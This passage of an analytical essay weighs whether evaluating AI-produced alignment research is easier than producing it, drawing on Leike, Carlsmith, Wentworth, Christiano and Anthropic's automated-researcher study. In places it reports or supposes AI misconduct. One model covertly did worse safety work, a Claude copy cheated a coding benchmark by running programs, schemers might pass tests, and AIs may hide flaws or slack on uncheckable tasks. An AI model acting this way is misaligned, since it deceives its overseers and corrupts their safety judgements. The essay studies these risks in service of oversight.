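A critic as able as the researcher may also lack its private information. Leike hopes that if one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, another copy would know to look for it. That is plausible if the second copy can see the flaw in the program. But if the first copy deliberately chose the "random" numbers for a training run, the second may know that this trick is possible without knowing whether the first used it. And a critic that could find a flaw may not try hard to do so, just as the OpenAI model covertly did worse work on some safety research.

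Under Leike's rule about discarding work, people can lose good work when the evidence for it is missing. Suppose an AI system writes a program that depends on a certain number being prime, because it has a reliable intuition that the number is prime but can't explain why. An AI critic points out the lack of evidence, and people throw the program away. They lose some good programs this way and may have to use slower ones, but they don't have to trust the intuition. Leike thinks even a large loss might be acceptable, because an automated researcher, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to compete with other products.

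This works when people can see that something is missing. In another case Leike discusses, an AI system designs a drug using predictions about human biology that it can't explain. Everyone can see that the drug needs testing, but a trial may end before a slow side effect appears. People then have to choose between discarding a drug that may be excellent and accepting a risk they can't measure. Untrusted code poses a further problem when it is dangerous to run, because people then have to check it without running it. Leike concedes that finding a hidden flaw this way could take longer than rewriting the program.

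The reply that human researchers can convince each other is weaker when the author is a more able AI system. Human colleagues have similar training, make familiar mistakes and usually want their work to be right, and an author can supply missing steps and answer questions. That they convince each other is good evidence that experts can evaluate well-explained work by other experts. But researchers can also convince each other of false claims, and a more able author might find that easier. Leike told Filan that experts disagree about which alignment research is good, and took this as a sign that the problem is hard and the field immature. Their disagreement is also a reason to doubt that they could all recognise a solution.

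### Which alignment research is easiest to check

"Alignment research" covers many kinds of work, so evaluation could be easier than production for some kinds and not others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this point in 2025. Like Leike, Carlsmith wanted to automate research at the level of top human experts and leave superintelligence for later.

Carlsmith distinguishes fields by how people evaluate results in them. In some fields, people mainly check whether a number improves, such as how accurately a model predicts text. What Carlsmith calls normal science, including much of biology and physics, takes more judgement about which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, but researchers can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, people rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

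Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research in this sense, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could check it with mathematics and astronomical observations. The category depends on the tools available to the evaluator rather than on how much thought the work required, so research can move between categories. For instance, debate was mostly theoretical when researchers proposed it in 2018, but they can now test it on real models.

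An experiment produces information that neither the researcher nor the evaluator had before, and a clear result may take little skill to read. A mathematical proof can also reduce the skill needed, for example when a computer checks each step. Conceptual research has neither advantage. Evaluating it usually takes about as much expertise as producing it, and Carlsmith points out that even experts have a poor record of agreeing.

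Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, such as experiments on how models behave after different kinds of training. Researchers can rerun these experiments quickly and examine every number inside a model, which biologists can't do with a brain. But someone still has to combine the results and judge whether a new system is safe. That judgement is at least partly conceptual, especially if the only direct test is to release the system and see whether it causes a disaster.

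People can also evaluate how research was produced instead of the research itself. You might trust a string theory textbook because you know how its authors work, even if you can't follow the equations. Like Goldman's novice, you would be relying on information about the authors instead of your own skill in the subject. Carlsmith points out that people routinely have such information about human colleagues, including good evidence that they are trying to do honest work, but have much less of it about AI systems. Direct evaluation of an AI system's research may therefore have to be more reliable than direct evaluation of human research has to be.

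Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance can always make up for a lack of skill. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems broke the job into small pieces and debated the difficult parts. Human physicists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman physics. But the first automated alignment researchers would only have to match the best human experts, so people would be checking work closer to a colleague's.

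Carlsmith's main hope is that automating the experimental work first would help with the rest. AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on evaluation methods. For example, they could put deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and see whether people with AI assistance find them. They could also have AI systems forecast the future of a simulated civilisation, then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

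These experiments may not show how a model behaves when nobody can check the answer. Suppose developers train a model on easy problems and it does well on harder ones that they can still check. As with Christiano's model that predicts what Alice will say, it may have learned to do good research or only to produce research that looks good to people. A *scheming* model, one that deliberately deceives its developers to gain power, could also behave well throughout the tests. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is particularly important to detect and prevent scheming before relying on this kind of evidence.

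### Automated researchers in 2026

By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment than ever. But in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks without a clear standard of success, despite the team spending much of 2025 on them. Automated alignment research is one of these tasks. Leike still expected people to understand what a human-level AI researcher was doing, because alignment research is their own area of expertise. This argument again assumes that the people and the AI have roughly equal skill, and Leike expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people no longer understand what models do.

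Leike's answer to the lack of progress was to concentrate on research that people can measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using feedback from a much weaker one, which stood in for human supervisors. Training scored 0 if the strong model only matched the weak one and 1 if it reached its best possible performance. If the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong one could get 80 percent, training that brings the strong model to 70 percent scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap.

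Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by refining earlier methods. The copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new problems, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. It made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4, though that was a single early trial.

This is good evidence that AI can produce useful alignment research when anyone can read the score. But the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a more able system on a new problem would not have. Even with the score, the researchers needed to understand the methods. In a coding task, where the strong model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, one copy of Claude found that it could run them and read off the answers. The researchers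 detected and disqualified this and other cheats. Anthropic warns that future methods may be much harder to understand.

Leike noted a similar limit when announcing the results, writing that most alignment research isn't "crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Anthropic had chosen this problem partly because better ways to learn from weak supervision might later help with research that is harder to measure. In a follow-up in August, Anthropic again chose problems where an objective benchmark can show whether a fix works, partly because it considered such problems safer to automate.

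The hardest alignment research may have no safe benchmark. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that people can often learn whether something works by trying it. A company can release a new model and see whether customers pay for it. But letting a powerful system try to take control is not an acceptable way to find out whether it would. Evaluators then need enough skill to judge the argument that the system is safe in advance, as engineers do with a bridge.

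Effort is also harder to monitor on such tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. This is one group's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what you would expect if training rewards effort mainly where someone can detect it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that Leike's plan could fail even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage it. Training may leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. These errors may not look like human mistakes, so reviewers' experience with human papers would be less useful. Human evaluators may be unable to assess some arguments at all. Many of the AI systems doing the research may also be copies of the same model, so they may all make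 the same mistake. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* adds that people can't easily separate out the parts that need judgement and check only those, because even routine work involves many small choices, such as which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention.

Leike suggested having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch a lucky result or a random slip, but it would do little about an error that every copy shares. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence when its errors are correlated. Suppose AI researchers design five safety tests, each with a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. All five will miss it one time in 100,000 if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they share a single blind spot. An evaluator could find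 no mistake in any of the five reports and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000.

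## The argument that checking is not easier, and the replies

Other critics reject the first step of Leike's argument, that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. Like the slogan's defenders, they don't always have the same resource in mind when they say "easier".

### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth traces the idea that verification is easier than generation to P versus NP. He objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P ≠ NP, that would only show that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*.

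Wentworth's counterexample is a program that *halts*, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "never halts". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

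This claim is about computability, meaning what a computer can do with unlimited time. It doesn't concern expertise or private information, since the checker can see all the code.

The comparison is also uneven, because the generator has to write only one program that halts, while the verifier has to be right about every program. Commenters on the post suggested a fairer comparison in which the generator has to list *all* the programs that halt, which is also impossible. The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular program is hard to check. For example, a program with no loops or recursion obviously halts.

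One commenter offered a better example of a single piece of work that is harder to check than to do. Multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that the result has exactly two prime factors without finding them. As with RSA-896, checking becomes easy if the generator also supplies the factors. Similarly, a customer could ask for a program to come with a proof that it halts.

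Another reply is that the verifier can reject work that is hard to check and ask again. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile. If you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for a simpler one. This works whenever something easy to check would serve you just as well.

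A sceptic in the thread answered that rejecting doubtful cases doesn't help against an adversary, who will look for work that seems fine but isn't. The defender replied that someone else could point out the trick. After looking at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, the defender thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once told where to look. The sceptic objected that people would mostly fail to notice the exceptions. The defender suggested looking for tricks that take ten or 100 hours to recognise, or that only experts can recognise, in software where an actual attack can settle the matter.

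The argument is now about time and skill, and the halting theorem is irrelevant to it. The defender's evidence is also about confirming a flaw that someone has already found, which is easier than showing that none are left.

### Flaws in household goods

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth makes a different argument, based on shopping. He expects that if he researched a random object in his home, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work that is flawed in similar ways.

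Buyers can miss flaws for several reasons, one of which is lack of time. Wentworth describes getting a sore neck from a badly placed screen. You adjust your neck without thinking, the pain comes hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the two. A few minutes in a shop wouldn't reveal the problem, but a week's trial might, and an ergonomist might see it at once.

Other flaws take expertise to find, and a buyer without it may not know what to ask. Suppose you pay a contractor to write part of an app and want to know whether the code is secure. Formal verification tools can help, but Wentworth thinks specifying what you want can take as much work as writing the code. A security expert might also distrust the tools' assumptions.

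Sometimes the buyer lacks information, as with credence goods. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether that connector was to blame, and finding out would be a large project.

Wentworth also says he couldn't verify a proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to check the proof's assumptions. That makes the choice hard to check, but it doesn't show that checking is harder than doing, because a manufacturer trying to build the best refrigerator for him would need to understand the same values.

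### Testing an air conditioner

Wentworth had earlier tried to establish one such flaw by experiment. A portable air conditioner with one hose heats some of the room's air and blows it out of the window, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A machine with two hoses draws the air it heats from outside instead. Wentworth thought buyers would pay for the second hose if they understood this.

Several commenters disagreed, so Wentworth (2022) announced a test and a prediction in *Preregistration*. According to *Preregistration*, the commenters' main evidence was that the difference in efficiency was typically only 20 to 30 percent and that the product-review site Wirecutter had found little difference in its own tests.

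Paul Christiano estimated the share of cooling that a one-hose machine loses as

(outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature).

The bottom of the fraction represents the heat that leaves with each unit of air, and the top represents the heat that comes back with its replacement. If it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, and the exhaust is 120°F, the machine loses 10/40, or 25 percent, of its cooling. A two-hose machine would then cool a third more. Christiano predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33 to 43 percent. Wentworth predicted an increase of at least 50 percent, and most likely around 100.

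Wentworth added a cardboard tube to his own one-hose machine and hung thermometers around the room. He ran the machine with and without the tube at two fan speeds, and also measured the temperature with the machine off.

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Advantage of two hoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees below outdoors, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Degrees below outdoors, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
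| Degrees below the room with the machine off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | About 100% |

On the measure announced in advance, both predictions were too high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because neighbouring rooms were cool, so that measure mostly reflected something other than the machine. Wentworth therefore compared the room with and without the machine running, and found that the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data. It had also been cooler outdoors when the machine was off, and one commenter's correction for that reduces the second hose's advantage to about 60 percent on high fan and 30 percent on low.

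Wentworth still concluded that one-hose air conditioners were a bad product and that buyers failed to recognise this, since a hose costs about $20 and the machines cost $300 to $500. Christiano stood by his estimate that using one hose typically loses 25 to 30 percent of the cooling, then raised it to 35 to 40 percent to allow for humidity. At the higher estimate, two hoses would cool 54 to 67 percent more than one, so he and Wentworth disagreed less about the machines than it seemed.

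They disagreed more about the buyers. Even with one hose, the room reached about 66°F, which is cool enough for most people. One commenter had known about two-hose machines but bought a one-hose model because it was cheaper and easier to connect every day. Another found that only three of the 694 portable models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses. That could mean buyers don't understand the problem or rarely need the extra cooling. We can't tell which from Wentworth's experiment, because it measured temperatures. A better test would be to explain the leak to buyers, offer them both designs at realistic prices, and see how many change their minds.

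A later comparison by the testing site RTINGS is no more decisive. *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* calls a two-hose machine and a rival "pretty evenly matched", despite the two-hose machine's theoretical advantage. But the machines differ in other ways, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the second hose.

The physics is public, so if buyers do miss this flaw, they lack expertise or time rather than private information. An official efficiency rating can partly replace expertise, but how well it does so depends on the conditions it assumes. Christiano found that the US rating reduced the score of one-hose machines by about 15 percent. He agreed that this reduction was too small, because the rating assumed an average of only 5.4°F of cooling.

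Christiano had also made two mistakes in his original estimate, which cancelled out. His guess for the exhaust temperature was too high, and he had missed a point about air leaks. He accepted that point when another commenter raised it, and connected this with his view that verification is easier than generation. This is a fair example of a skill gap, though a small one, since Christiano thought he would have found the point himself within a few hours.

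### What delegation requires

Several commenters on Wentworth's 2024 post replied that he was attacking the wrong claim. You can tell that a bottle is watertight without being able to make one. The bottle may have other flaws, but they count against the slogan that checking is easier than doing only if making a better bottle would be easier than finding them.

Wentworth answered that if people's survival depends on an AI system having a property they can't verify, they can't safely delegate alignment to others, however many other properties they can check. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether it understands "human" as we do.

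This answer is about whether checking is good enough, while the commenters were comparing it with doing. For delegation, Wentworth is right that whether checking is good enough matters more. Suppose checking is 100 times faster than doing, 90 percent of the work you receive is good, and you accept all the good pieces but also one in ten of the bad ones. You will then accept one bad piece for every 100 you receive. If a good piece is worth $100 and an accepted bad one costs you $1,000, you gain $80 per piece on average. If an accepted bad piece costs $1 million, you lose $9,910 per piece, and to break even you would have to catch more than 99.9 percent of the bad pieces.

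Delegation can also make sense when checking takes longer than doing. A shop owner might spend 60 hours testing a booking system that took a programmer 40 hours to write, but the shop owner can't program and so couldn't have written it.

In the earlier thread about halting programs, a sceptic said that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing an error meant a death sentence. The defender replied that nobody would be competent to write them on those terms either. This is a good defence of the comparison between reviewing and writing, but it gives no reason to trust the reviewers. If neither authors nor reviewers are reliable enough, it is sensible not to rely on the paper.

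That may not be an option with AI. One commenter on the 2024 post assumes that people can't stop AI progress and will soon have to align systems much more capable than current ones. If the current systems are aligned, their help should improve the odds of success. If they aren't, people are probably in serious trouble whether or not they delegate. On these assumptions, a verifier only has to make delegation safer than the alternative. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 5 percent for people working alone and 3 percent with delegation, they should delegate, but also look hard for a way to wait.

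Checks can help with that decision even when they miss some bad systems. Another commenter pointed out that developers can detect some of the many forms of strategic deception. If they keep finding the simpler forms, they have reason to change their training methods or stop. The checks help only if developers act on what they find, and finding nothing would be weaker evidence that the system is safe.

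### Choosing the work that looks best

In another post about automating alignment research, Leike called the AI system that would do it a "minimal viable product" for alignment. A critic objected that if people select research because it looks good to them, they also select for research that fools them, so evaluation isn't really easier than generation. This concern is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

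Suppose an AI system writes plans and a reviewer gives each a score out of ten. Twenty percent are sound and score 8. Another 79 percent have flaws the reviewer can see, and score less than 5. The last 1 percent have a flaw the reviewer can't see, and score 9 because their expected results look better when the flaw is ignored. The reviewer chooses the plan with the highest score.

| Plans to choose from | Chance of choosing a sound plan | Chance of choosing a visibly flawed plan | Chance of choosing a plan with a hidden flaw |
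|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 10 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | Almost 0 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | Almost 0 | More than 99.9% |

A reviewer does much better choosing from ten plans than being given only one, because the ten probably include a sound plan. With 1,000 plans, at least one almost certainly has a hidden flaw, and a flawed plan gets the highest score. The reviewer sees the top score go up and has no sign that anything is wrong.

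The result depends on hidden flaws making plans look better than sound ones. If flawed and sound plans both scored 8 and the reviewer broke ties at random, the chance of choosing a plan with a hidden flaw would never rise above about 5 percent. A plan that ignores a difficulty will often look simpler or more ambitious than one that deals with it, though this needn't be true in every field.

Selection makes the reviewer's verdict less reliable, although a plan takes just as long to write or read. The reviewer then needs more time, skill or information to be as reliable as before, so any of the three gaps can shrink or reverse.

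- If the reviewer lacks time, the winning plans will tend to have flaws that take longer to find than the time allowed. Suppose an extra hour per plan would reveal half of the hidden flaws. The chance of choosing one from 100 plans falls from 63 to 39 percent, but from 1,000 plans it is still more than 99 percent.
- If the reviewer lacks skill, the winning plans will tend to have flaws that only a better expert would recognise.
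- If the reviewer lacks private information, the winning plans will tend to be those whose problems don't show in anything the reviewer receives, like the failed installations with identical logs.

One participant in the discussion of Leike's proposal gave a counting argument that makes the danger look much greater. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of them would work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. Another participant guessed that five years of study by Christiano might reduce the promising ones to 2^150, but even then only about one in a quadrillion would work.

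A defender of delegation replied that the same count applies to proposals by people, yet people's persuasive proposals aren't nearly that bad, because the count leaves out how authors arrive at their proposals. The critic answered that human authors can examine their own reasoning, and can trust the process as well as the result. This difference is real, but it is a reason to find out how an AI system produces its proposals, which we can't learn by counting possible documents. The argument's conclusion also depends mostly on made-up exponents.

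The defender's main reply was that whether delegating alignment research is easier than doing it depends on how well people can evaluate it, so an argument that gives the same answer for almost any evaluator must be wrong. The example with the plans supports this. If only one plan in 100,000 had a flaw that the reviewer couldn't see, the chance of choosing such a plan from 1,000 would be about 1 percent instead of nearly 100. The defender thought that fooling people is easier than doing good work when they evaluate the work briefly, but that this changes rapidly when they take longer and have well-informed critics to help. This has yet to be tested for alignment research.

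Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good proposals from ones that only look good, and he doubted that unaided people could reject every bad one. He worried less about people rejecting good ones, because developers can use more computation to produce more proposals.

Whether it is safe to generate more plans depends on how the reviewer chooses among them. A reviewer who takes the first plan that scores at least 8 has about a 5 percent chance of getting a hidden flaw, however many plans they reject first. A reviewer who takes the highest-scoring of 100 plans has a 63 percent chance. So the earlier advice to send back unclear work can be sound even though choosing the most impressive work is dangerous. But if the system learns from each rejection, later plans may have more hidden flaws. Another participant suggested training systems to imitate existing alignment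 research instead of rewarding them for pleasing evaluators, which would avoid much of the pressure toward hidden flaws.

Learning to evaluate well enough may also be a large part of the work. One participant guessed that designing the AES cipher took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher. The designers needed that knowledge too, so this doesn't show that checking a cipher is harder than designing one. But if alignment is similar, people may have to do much of the research themselves before they can safely delegate the rest.
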